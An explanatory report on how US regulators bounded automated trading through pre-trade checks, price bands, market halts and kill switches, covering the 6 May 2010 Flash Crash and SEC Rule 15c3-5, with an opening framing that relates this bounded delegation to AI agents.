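# Pre-Trade Risk Controls and Circuit Breakers: Limiting Automated Trading, and Whether the Method Suits AI Delegation

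## How trading was automated and how it can be limited

In automated trading, computer programs choose which securities to trade, at what price and when, and send the orders themselves. Automated trading replaced most manual dealing in shares and futures in the United States between the late 1980s and the early 2010s. Some of the programs failed and caused large losses. Regulators mostly kept the automation but limited it with automatic checks on each order, price ranges outside which no trade may happen, trading halts, and switches that cut a firm off from the market. This is a form of bounded delegation, in which a machine decides and acts on its own within limits it cannot change.

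Securities markets offer more than fifteen years of evidence on whether limiting what a machine may do keeps the harm tolerable when competitive pressure prevents anyone from giving it up. This evidence also bears on AI agents (systems built on an AI model that plan and carry out a sequence of actions without approval for each one), because the people and companies that use them compete with one another too.

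### Orders, order books and the firms involved

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of a security. A market order trades at whatever price is available, while a limit order sets the worst price the sender will accept. An exchange is a registered venue that collects orders from many firms and matches buyers with sellers. It keeps limit orders that it cannot match immediately in the order book, a list ranked by price.

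Suppose the highest waiting offer to buy a share is $20.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $20.02. A market order to buy 300 shares trades at $20.02 if at least 300 shares are on sale at that price. If only 100 are, the other 200 trade at the next price up, and at higher prices still if needed. A large enough order can therefore push the price a long way by itself, and a smaller order can do so when few orders are waiting.

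Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. They constantly risk losing money on stale quotes, which are offers at out-of-date prices. If news lifts the value of a share to $20.10 while a market maker is still offering it at $20.02, the first trader to buy it gains eight cents a share at the market maker's expense.

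Investors must trade on US exchanges through a broker-dealer, a registered firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, because only broker-dealers may be exchange members. The broker-dealer is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, including orders from a customer's program, even when the customer has "naked access", a direct connection with no checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share markets, described both rules in a proposal on market access (SEC, 2010).

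Stock index futures also matter for the cases. A stock index future is a contract that sets a price now for the level of a share index, such as the S&P 500, on a later date. Traders use it to bet on the whole market, or to insure against a fall, without trading 500 separate shares. It trades on a futures exchange under a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), but arbitrage ties its price closely to share prices. When the future gets cheap relative to the shares, programs buy the future and sell the shares until the gap closes. A sudden fall in one market therefore spreads to the other almost at once.

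### The path of one order

A person at a pension fund might decide to sell 500,000 shares and hand the order to a trading program. To avoid driving the price down, the program splits this "parent" order into hundreds or thousands of small "child" orders and spreads them over time, often varying their size and timing at random.

Each child order then goes through the same steps. The program generates the order, and the fund's own systems may check it. It then goes to the broker-dealer, whose systems may check it again before sending it on under the broker-dealer's identifier. At the exchange, a front end receives the message and passes it to the matching engine, the software that compares it with the order book. The order either trades or joins the book. The exchange publishes the result on a data feed, and other firms' programs read it and respond with their own orders. According to the CFTC's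 *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), the whole cycle took as little as a few milliseconds in many cases.

No one reviews individual child orders before they reach the market. The CFTC describes manual control as having shifted "upstream" to design and "downstream" to supervision. Designers work out beforehand which market conditions the trading program could meet and how it may respond, and operators watch it run and shut it down if it goes wrong. Both jobs are hard, because designers have to foresee unusual conditions and operators have to notice trouble while it is still small.

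### From the trading floor to the matching engine

In 1975, when Congress ordered the creation of a national market system, exchanges with manual trading floors dominated US share dealing. The crash of October 1987 showed how badly manual trading coped with heavy volume. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, Nasdaq's dealers relied on telephones that could not keep up with its automated quotes, and market makers pulled out of SOES, its automatic system for small orders, which was then voluntary. The next year an improved version became compulsory for them. Day traders soon found that they could use it to buy or sell before slow market makers updated their prices, and they became known as "SOES bandits".

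The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) moved its paper order books onto computers within eighteen months of the crash, but the specialist, the market maker assigned to a stock on the floor, "still had to basically press the button", as the economist Larry Harris told the SEC Historical Society. Trading there stayed mainly manual until October 2006. A 2005 SEC regulation had by then removed a rule protecting manual quotations from being bypassed by trades elsewhere at worse prices, and the NYSE responded by offering fully automated access.

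The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reported that between January 2005 and October 2009, the average time to execute a small order at the NYSE fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7, and the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1%. The NYSE lost share even as it got faster, while it also faced new rivals and new rules, so the figures show how quickly trading moved elsewhere but not why. Futures trading also became mostly electronic, with 91.5% of exchange volume traded that way in 2012, by the CFTC's count.

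The better argument that human approval puts a trading firm at a disadvantage involves stale quotes, which are offers left at outdated prices. If a market maker's employee needs two seconds to approve each order and its rivals react in milliseconds, the firm will be too slow to take their outdated offers when a share's value jumps. Worse, its own outdated offer will stay in the order book for those two seconds, and faster firms will take it. A more attentive or better-paid employee would not help, because no person can read and decide in a few milliseconds.

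This pressure affects some traders more than others. The pension fund can easily have someone approve the sale of 500,000 shares, because a few seconds hardly matter to a decision that took weeks. Market makers and arbitrageurs can't wait, because their profit depends on reacting first. The pension fund trades against their orders, so it is hard to exempt them as a special case.

### Forbid it, require approval, or set limits

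A regulator could ban automated trading, but the market would lose its benefits on ordinary trading days. According to the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some kinds of it may make periods of stress worse.

One possible compromise is to require a person to approve each decision, and US exchanges have tried something close to this. In 1987 the trader Thomas Peterffy wired a Nasdaq terminal to his own computer so that it could trade without anyone typing. A Nasdaq official objected that all orders had to come through the keyboard and gave him a week to comply. Peterffy's engineers satisfied the rule by building a robot with rubber fingers that typed the orders, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow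 Down* (2012).

Options exchanges made a more careful attempt in 2000. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2000) let the Chicago Board Options Exchange bar computer-generated orders from its order routing system if they qualified for automatic execution. Customers had to supply "manual input", such as typing the terms into a screen. Computer-generated orders could still reach the floor by telephone. Susquehanna, a trading firm that supported the rule, pointed out that a professional could have somebody press one key to send an order that a program had composed, and call the order manual. The exchange agreed that this might defeat the rule's purpose and said it could clarify the rule later.

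Interactive Brokers, which Peterffy had founded, objected to such rules in its *Comment Letter on CBOE 00 57*. The International Securities Exchange (ISE) had a similar rule, but it did not last long. The exchange allowed several more types of computer-generated order in August 2004, and its *Elimination of Rule 717(f) (Electronic Orders)* (2005) announced the end of all the remaining restrictions.

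The options rules existed to protect market makers from faster customers who exploited option prices that lagged behind the underlying share. Nobody designed them to catch a faulty program, so their repeal is weak evidence about whether approval could work as a safety measure. Susquehanna's worry still applies to approval used for safety, because an exchange can verify that someone pressed a key but not that the person thought about the order first.

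Even a person who is thinking can make a mistake that a very simple program would catch. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at one yen. Exchange rules did not allow the firm to cancel the resulting trade. The SEC pointed out that an automatic check comparing the order's price with the quoted price would have stopped the order.

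That leaves the third response, letting the program trade on its own within limits. The regulator has to specify what no strategy may do, but it does not have to understand the strategy or judge whether a particular trade is wise. A computer can enforce these limits about as fast as the program trades.

### Where the limits sit

Four kinds of limit act at different points on the order's path.

| Limit | Who operates it | What it measures | When it acts |
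|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade control | The trading firm, its broker-dealer or the exchange, often all three | The order's size and price, the sender's credit, the rate of messages | Before the order reaches the order book |
| Price band | The exchange | The gap between a proposed trade's price and the security's recent average price | When a trade would fall outside the band |
| Market halt | The exchanges together | The fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | Once the index is down by a set percentage |
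| Kill switch | The trading firm, the firm that guarantees its trades, or the exchange | A breach of preset tolerances, or a person's judgement that something is wrong | After the fault has appeared |

Pre-trade controls include several tests that catch different errors. The SEC (2010) gave an example when it adopted its rule on market access. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and runs for two minutes before anyone notices, sending 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total. Yet each order is worth only $6,000 and has an ordinary price. A limit on order size would pass them all, as would the price check that would have prevented Mizuho's loss. Stopping this program requires a limit on the running total, such as a credit limit, or a cap on messages per second.

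Not all firms adopted the full set of controls on their own. Two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed nine proprietary trading firms for a 2012 report, which the CFTC summarized. All nine had maximum order sizes, limits on their positions during the day, and kill buttons, but only half had price checks on their orders.

Even with a complete set of checks, a broker-dealer sees only its own orders, not the rest of the market's. If hundreds of firms each sell modest amounts at once, every order can pass every check while prices collapse. Price bands and market halts cover that case because they depend only on prices, not on who sent the orders. In the version that US exchanges began to introduce in 2013, the band sits a set percentage above and below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading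 in that share pauses for five minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading in all shares, had thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%. Trading in stock index futures stops at the same time, since sellers could otherwise continue there. Because these controls depend only on prices, they cannot distinguish a fall caused by a broken program from one caused by bad news.

A kill switch cancels all the open orders of a firm or program and blocks new ones until, in the CFTC's description, the appropriate people allow trading to resume. It cannot undo trades that have already happened, so its value depends almost entirely on how soon someone uses it. In the SEC's example, another $6 million in orders goes out with each second of delay.

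Pre-trade checks delay an order when they must finish before it can proceed, and these firms compete on speed. The CFTC warned that traders have an incentive to cut latency, the delay between a decision to trade and the order's arrival, by trimming their pre-trade controls, and that this could lead to a race to the bottom. A futures industry working group had already reported in 2010 that such controls had become "a point of negotiation" between trading firms and the clearing firms that guarantee their trades. The same competition that makes human approval impractical therefore also weakens the limits if each firm is free to choose its own. A careful firm can run thorough checks without losing ground only if its rivals must run them too, which is a reason to impose the checks by rule and keep them out of the trading firm's control. The SEC proposed such a rule for broker-dealers in January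 2010 but had not yet adopted it on 6 May, when US share prices fell by more than 5% in a matter of minutes.

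## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, US share and futures prices fell steeply on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, then recovered almost as fast. The fall briefly erased $862 billion of share value, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* (2010). The checks the SEC had proposed in January would probably not have prevented it. The largest seller that afternoon had a legitimate reason to sell, and its program split the sale into small orders, which can each pass a check on size and price.

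*Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published by CFTC and SEC staff within two weeks of the crash, reported no evidence of a mistyped order or of hacking. The staff's fuller reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), followed in September.

### A program that sold 9% of the volume

Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are electronically traded futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company owned a large portfolio of shares and wanted protection against further falls. The regulators did not name it, but FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that Reuters had identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas.

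The company used a program to carry out the sale. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the minute before. It took no account of the price or of how quickly the sale was going. If the market's volume doubles, a program like this sells twice as fast:

| Contracts traded in the last minute | Contracts the program sells in the next | Time to sell 75,000 at that pace |
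|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 900 | 83 minutes |
| 20,000 | 1,800 | 42 minutes |
| 40,000 | 3,600 | 21 minutes |

The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large, using both human traders and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, according to CFTC and SEC staff.

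A volume target usually keeps a large seller from swamping the market. High volume normally means many buyers, so the program sells quickly when buyers are plentiful and slows down when they are scarce. On 6 May, however, volume rose while buyers were disappearing.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding large positions for long. After several minutes they had as many contracts as they wanted and began to sell too, often to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The CFTC and SEC staff called this a "hot-potato" effect.

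Every resale added to the market's volume, and so increased the number of contracts the fund's program would sell next. Suppose the program sells 900 contracts in one minute, and high-frequency traders resell each one ten times within that minute. These resales add 9,000 contracts to the volume, so the program sells an extra 810 in the next minute, although no new buyer has arrived. If each contract the program sells changes hands more than 11 times a minute, counting the program's own sale, those trades alone are enough to make the program sell faster. A minimum price would have broken this loop by stopping the program's sales once the market fell below it.

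Arbitrage then spread the fall to the share market, lowering the prices of individual shares and of SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the S&P 500.

### The five-second pause in futures

By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The fund's program had been selling an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute, so it alone could have filled all of these orders in less than half a minute. The E-mini had fallen 9.2% below the previous day's close, according to initial data that SEC and CFTC (2010) staff presented later that month.

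At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, automatically stopped trading in it for five seconds. The exchange's safeguard, Stop Logic, deals with stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. If many of these orders are waiting just below the current price, each sale can trigger the next. Before a trade goes through, the exchange's software checks whether the stop-loss orders the trade would trigger could push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way, or roughly half a percent. If so, the software pauses the market.

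Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, the exchange then restarted trading with the same kind of auction it used each morning, which matched the accumulated orders at a single price. Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed at 2:45:33 and began to recover shortly afterwards. By 3:08 the futures contract had regained nearly all it had lost in the sudden drop.

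The fund's program kept selling during the recovery. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, then sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, at well over twice its earlier average pace. The biggest seller had sped up, so prices recovered because buyers came back.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving those buyers time to act. The timing supports this explanation, as does the fact that the pause stopped the reselling and let offers to buy build up before the next trade. But we can't tell from one pause what would have happened without it, and buyers might have come back anyway once they noticed how cheap the futures contract had become.

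### How individual shares fell to a penny

Most shares fell about as far as the overall market. In the preliminary data, about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. The other 14% fell further, and a few traded at one cent. Many of the worst trades happened after the futures contract had started to recover. The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered because its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the Dow fell at most 9.2% from the previous close.

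A safety measure contributed to the collapse in those shares. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop trading automatically if prices moved beyond a set threshold, so that staff could find out what was happening before the firm risked more money. When CFTC and SEC staff interviewed these firms, some said they had worried that their price data was wrong, and others had feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms kept trading, others offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely.

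Pausing is sensible for a single firm, because it could lose a great deal of money within seconds if it keeps buying when its data is wrong or there really has been a disaster. But the firms all watch the same prices. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares at around $40, and each pauses after a 5% fall. If one firm pauses alone because of a technical fault, the other nine still offer to buy 9,000 shares. If the price falls by 5%, all ten pause at nearly the same time and no offers to buy are left. The next seller then pushes the price down much further, which triggers pauses at any firms with higher thresholds. A firm could not have solved this by setting a higher threshold, because it would have had to take all of the selling alone.

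Once the real offers had gone, only stub quotes were left in some shares. A stub quote is an offer at a price so far from the market that nobody expects it to trade, such as an offer to buy at a penny a share. Market makers had to quote both buying and selling prices at all times, and they used stub quotes to meet this duty nominally when they did not want to trade. A market order to sell 500 shares of a $40 stock could therefore bring in $5 instead of $20,000. Stop-loss orders made this worse, because many turn into market orders once the price reaches a chosen level.

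Some of these orders came from ordinary investors, but many of the sales at stub prices were short sales, in which the seller sells borrowed shares. Among the trades that exchanges later cancelled, short sales made up about 70% of those against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the next five minutes, according to a preliminary analysis by CFTC and SEC staff.

About 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were ETFs. The staff suggested that market makers in these funds may have withdrawn because they could no longer hedge their risk by trading the underlying shares.

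The share market also had no equivalent to the pause in futures. CME could stop all E-mini trading at once because it took place on one exchange, but the same share traded on many exchanges and private venues. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed trading in a share after a sharp move, but orders could go to other venues, where trading continued at full speed. Some people told the staff that this removed offers from the market and made prices swing more, while others believed the slowdown had attracted buyers. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for ETFs, under a rule that let them bypass any exchange that was repeatedly slow to respond.

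### Cancelled trades and the ban on stub quotes

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees US broker-dealers, agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60% or more away from the security's price at 2:40. Their rules already let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning trades at obviously wrong prices. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. At the time, share trades took three business days to settle, so the exchanges could cancel them before any shares or money had moved.

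The exchanges could therefore undo only a small part of the damage. They cancelled roughly 0.3% of the 7.1 million or so trades that initial data from SEC and CFTC staff showed for those 20 minutes. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, but a sale at $17 stood, and that seller lost more than half the share's value.

Cancelling trades can also hurt the traders who help to stop a crash. Suppose a firm buys shares at $15 during the collapse and sells them at $25 a moment later. If the exchange cancels the purchase but lets the sale stand, the firm has sold shares it does not own. If it has to buy them back at $40, it loses $15 a share. Some firms told CFTC and SEC staff that they had considered this risk while their systems were paused. CME Group asked for uniform standards for cancelling trades, set in advance. The Trade reported that by November the SEC had approved rules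 requiring exchanges to clarify when and how they would cancel trades.

The SEC approved a ban on stub quotes in the same month, and it took effect on 6 December. Market makers had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best available price. This distance ranged from 8% to 30%, depending on the case (Langton, 2010, *SEC approves new rule blocking market maker 'stub quotes'*). A quote could drift another 1.5% away before the market maker had to replace it. With an 8% limit and a best price of $40, for example, a market maker had to bid at least $36.80, and had to replace the bid if it was later more than 9.5% below the best price.

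This stopped market makers from meeting their duty to quote with prices far from the market. Because the limit moves down with the best price, it prevents a sudden drop to a penny but not a long fall. The SEC dealt with falls in single shares separately, through trading halts it had approved in June.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group responded the day after the September report, arguing that the fund's sale was a legitimate hedge and far too small to have driven the market. The fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

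The first two figures are less convincing than they look. Total volume counts a contract again every time it changes hands, and high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts around. A better measure is how many contracts other traders were willing to keep. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and other intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts between 3 and 6 May, less than a tenth of what the fund sold. Most of the sale had to go to longer-term buyers, who needed either more time or a lower price. The 5% share may also partly reflect the program's one-minute delay. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the first minute's volume is only 4.5% of the second's.

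CME's third figure, that the program sold faster during the recovery than during the fall, is harder to dismiss. The program's selling can't explain the crash unless buyers were also unusually scarce before the recovery. However, CME had a reason to play down the role of futures, because it owned the exchange where they traded.

Another dispute was over whether high-frequency traders caused the crash or made it worse by leaving the market. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each account. They grouped accounts by their trading on the first three days, then checked, second by second, whether the relationship between price changes and the contracts an account held was different on 6 May. During the crash, this relationship stayed the same for high-frequency traders but changed for a slower group of intermediaries that the researchers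 called market makers.

This is good evidence that high-frequency traders did not suddenly switch strategy, but it does not show that their usual strategy was harmless in a crash. Over the first three days, they tended to buy just before prices rose, which fits a theory that they profit by trading against slower traders' stale quotes. The data also covered only completed trades, so it could not show which firms had cancelled their offers to buy.

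Later studies, as Kirilenko and colleagues summarize them, do not settle the question. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers to come to it. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that about half of its orders were market orders. They also argued that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down, which would have cut futures sellers off from buyers in the share market. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that, hours before the crash, market makers were at unusual risk of losing money to better-informed traders, which could explain why they were so ready to withdraw.

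In April 2015 the US authorities charged a new suspect in the case, the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that you intend to cancel. His program typically placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never traded. Anyone looking at the order book would have seen what looked like heavy selling about to arrive, and might have sold first or bought less.

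Sarao settled the CFTC's case in 2016 and admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book on 6 May. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program's orders totalled $170 million to $200 million that day and made up 20% to 29% of sell orders in the book. The program changed them more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. He agreed to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government find other market cheats.

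The original investigators had missed him. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, said that the investigators had the entire order book but did not look for spoofing because they were not thinking about it, according to Treasury & Risk (2015). His comment weakens any claim that the 2010 report identified all the causes.

Still, the case that Sarao caused the crash is weak. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, although he kept placing other spoof orders until about 2:45. He also admitted to manipulating the market successfully on at least 11 other days, and none of those days had a similar crash. His admission was part of a settlement, so no trial tested how much difference his orders made.

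The fund's sale alone was not enough to cause a crash either. The company had sold as many contracts before without one, though it had spread that sale over hours and taken account of the price. The most plausible explanation is that a nervous market was already short of buyers, Sarao's orders made it look worse, and the fund's program then sold without any limit on price. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton had concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010), more than four years before Sarao was charged, that "there was no one culprit".

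## The Market Access Rule: checks on every order before it reaches an exchange

The Market Access Rule, formally SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires US broker-dealers to run automatic checks on every order before it reaches an exchange. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash of 6 May, and changed little before adopting it on 3 November, so it was not a response to the crash. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the release that adopted the rule, uses the crash as an example of how quickly a price shock can spread.

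The proposal cited smaller accidents. On 30 September 2008, a flood of mistaken orders from one firm drove Google's shares down by as much as 93%, and Nasdaq had to cancel many trades and correct the closing price. In September 2009, the broker-dealer Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller firm that traded through it far exceeded its credit limit. The exchange had sent Southwest alerts during the day, according to the SEC, but the smaller firm kept trading until the close. Apparently, no automatic control blocked the firm's orders once it had passed the limit.

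### Naked access

A broker-dealer could let customers trade electronically under its identifier in two ways. With direct market access, the customer's orders passed through the broker-dealer's systems to the exchange. With sponsored access, the orders bypassed those systems and went to the exchange directly or, sometimes, through an outside technology firm. Naked access was sponsored access without pre-trade checks. The broker-dealer was legally responsible for the trading but might not know it was happening. Some broker-dealers relied only on the customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

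The rule's main target was naked access, in which orders reached an exchange without any broker-dealer checking them. The usual estimate is that naked access made up 38% of the average daily volume of US share trading, a figure the SEC took from a newspaper article about a study by Aite Group, a research firm. Lime Brokerage, a broker-dealer that wrote to the SEC in support of regulation, gave a range of 10% to 38%.

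Customers liked the arrangement because it was faster and cheaper and helped keep their trading strategies secret. Broker-dealers earned fees from these customers and could also pay less for each trade by gathering many of them under one identifier, because exchanges gave discounts to members that traded large volumes.

Existing rules did little to stop it. The New York Stock Exchange and FINRA had mostly issued advice. The SEC approved a stricter Nasdaq rule in January 2010, but it covered only trading on Nasdaq, and the exchange postponed it for almost a year.

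### Why careful broker-dealers might have given in

Some broker-dealers refused to offer naked access because they thought it too risky. The SEC argued that without a rule, these firms "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it anyway.

A simple game with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose two broker-dealers, A and B, compete for fast trading firms whose business is worth $10 million a year. If both offer the same terms, they split the business equally. If only one offers naked access, it gets $9 million and the other gets $1 million. Naked access also leads to accidents. These cost the broker-dealer that offers it an average of $2 million a year, and they cost its rival $1 million through disrupted markets and cancelled trades. Each firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

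| | B checks orders | B offers naked access |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks orders** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 0, B: 7 |
| **A offers naked access** | A: 7, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B checks its customers' orders, A earns $7 million by offering naked access and $5 million by checking. If B offers naked access, A earns $2 million by doing the same and nothing by checking. A does better with naked access in both cases, and so does B. They therefore earn $2 million each, although each would have earned $5 million if both had checked. Promising each other to check would not help much, because each would gain $2 million by breaking the promise.

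A rule that binds only A leaves A worse off, earning nothing while B earns $7 million. Nasdaq's own rule had a similar weakness, because a customer who disliked it could send orders to another exchange. A rule that binds both firms leaves only the top left cell, where each earns $5 million. Even if the checks cost each firm $1 million a year, both are $2 million better off than without the rule.

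The rule has to be enforced, though, because either firm could still gain by cheating. If the checks cost nothing, the gain is $2 million a year whatever the other firm does, so the expected penalty has to be larger than that. If regulators catch one cheat in ten, the fine must exceed $20 million. If the checks cost $1 million, the gain rises to $3 million and the fine must exceed $30 million.

Both firms in this game offer naked access, but some real broker-dealers had refused to. The model can account for this if firms expect different losses. A broker-dealer that expects accidents to cost it more than $4 million a year, instead of $2 million, does better by checking orders whatever its rival does. Others may have served customers who did not care about milliseconds. The SEC forecast that such firms might start offering naked access, and that they had not yet done so is weak evidence against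 the forecast.

Still, some firms in the business described the problem similarly. Wedbush Securities, a broker-dealer, told the SEC that some checks should apply to all orders, because this would remove the speed advantage of skipping them and so encourage firms to use them. The trading firm GETCO wanted the rule to cover broker-dealers' trading for themselves as well, so that all firms would face common expectations. The SEC agreed. If the rule had covered only customers' orders, a broker-dealer's own traders could have reached the market faster than its customers.

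### Limits on money and on mistakes

The rule covers any broker-dealer with direct access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that also matches buyers and sellers. The SEC estimated that there were 1,375 such firms. The rule applies to shares, options, bonds and other securities traded on these venues.

Each firm must set a credit threshold for every customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. Its systems must reject any order that would take the total over the threshold. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders.

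In one of the SEC's examples, someone means to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit threshold can't distinguish them, and a limit on the number of shares would be less likely to block the wrong order than the right one. A check that compares the order's price with the current market price would catch the error.

Stopping the faulty program in the SEC's example, which sends 1,000 orders a second worth $6,000 each, requires a different check. A $10 million credit threshold would let through 1,666 orders and reject the next, less than two seconds after the fault began. If the orders were identical, a limit of 50 copies a second would stop the program after $300,000 in orders.

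These figures count every order as soon as the customer sends it. Goldman Sachs proposed counting only orders that had traded, so that the broker-dealer would block further orders and cancel open ones once trades had taken the customer over the limit. Suppose a customer with a limit of $1 million enters $3 million of orders to buy slightly below the market price. Under Goldman's proposal, the customer has used none of its limit until an order trades. If the price drops, all of the orders may trade before the broker-dealer can cancel them, and the customer will have bought three times its limit. The SEC insisted on counting orders when they are entered, because a broker-dealer may learn of the trades too late to keep the customer within its limit.

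However, this overstates the risk of firms that cancel most of their orders, as many market makers do. The SEC therefore let broker-dealers apply a discount based on how likely an order is to trade. If only 5% of a market maker's orders normally trade, its broker-dealer might count $200 million of open orders as $10 million. The broker-dealer must keep checking that the discount model is accurate.

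Such a discount is least reliable in a crash. If prices fall quickly through all the market maker's offers to buy, most of the $200 million may trade within seconds. The orders are already in the book, so a pre-trade check can no longer reject them. The discount brings back part of the danger that the SEC saw in Goldman's proposal. Without the discount, though, the market maker could place only a twentieth as many orders under the same limit, and other traders would find fewer offers to trade against.

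Limits also become harder to manage when a customer trades at several venues. In another SEC example, a customer has a total limit of $1,000,000 and access to five venues. The broker-dealer can run a separate check at each venue with a limit of $200,000. Even if the customer hasn't used its limit at one venue, the broker-dealer can't raise the limit at another. A customer who wants to place $300,000 of orders on only one exchange will have a third of them rejected, despite using less than a third of its total limit. But if each venue allowed the full $1,000,000, the customer could place $5,000,000 of orders in all. A single running total for all venues lets the customer use its whole limit at any of them, but it requires the separate checks to share information or every order to pass through the same system.

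The rule also requires checks for legal compliance. For example, a broker-dealer's systems must block orders that break rules on trading halts or involve securities the customer may not trade. Only people the broker-dealer has approved may use the trading systems, and its surveillance staff must immediately receive a report of each trade.

### Who controls the checks

The checks must be under the broker-dealer's "direct and exclusive control". Only its staff may decide to change a limit, and they must be able to monitor the checks in real time. The customer may add tighter limits but can't loosen the broker-dealer's.

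The broker-dealer may buy its software from another company, including an exchange, if that company is independent of the customer. The broker-dealer can't rely on checks that the customer or its affiliates designed, built or maintained. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, objected that customers' technology could be just as effective. The SEC accepted that some customers had good systems but did not want customers "to, in effect, police themselves". It also said it would look at the real relationship between customer and supplier, so a company with a large business interest in the customer might not count as independent even if neither owned the other.

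The one exception applies when the customer is itself a registered broker-dealer that knows the final investor better. Under a written contract, that customer can take over some of the legal checks, such as watching the investor's account for manipulation. The firm that provides market access remains responsible and has to review how well the arrangement works. It can't hand over the credit thresholds or the checks for mistaken orders in this way.

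At least once a year, the broker-dealer must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Several firms objected to the certification requirement. One trading firm suggested that another officer could sign, and Lek Securities predicted that a chief executive without technical expertise would need a consultant costing $500,000 to $1 million a year. The SEC kept the requirement because it wanted the most senior manager to be responsible. It estimated that the job would take five hours a year and valued that time at $4,055 an hour, based on the pay of chief executives at large banks.

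According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, SEC staff said in April 2014 guidance that a firm could not meet the rule by sending an order to the exchange and then trying to cancel it before it traded, a method known as "chase and cancel". The firm also could not let an order that failed its checks go to the exchange in scrambled form. The guidance does not explain why firms wanted to use these methods, but a likely reason is speed, since an order sent before its check has finished is not delayed by the check.

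### Why the rule would not have stopped the seller of 6 May

The Market Access Rule covers securities, and the 2014 guidance confirmed that it does not apply to ordinary futures contracts, as Mondaq reported. It therefore does not cover trades like the sale of 75,000 E-mini futures by a mutual fund company's program in the Flash Crash.

The same checks would probably have made no difference if they had applied to futures. The company meant to sell, so there was no mistake to detect. A credit threshold protects the broker-dealer from a customer who can't pay, and this customer had a large portfolio of shares. A broker-dealer that had agreed to handle a $4.1 billion sale would presumably have set the threshold high enough to allow it.

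A price check would have passed the orders too. It usually compares each order with the current market price, which was falling along with the orders. Suppose a check rejects any sale more than 5% below the latest price. A program can push the price down 1% ten times in a row without triggering the check, even though the price ends up almost 10% lower. The danger came from how much the program sold in total relative to what buyers were willing to take, and none of the rule's checks measures that.

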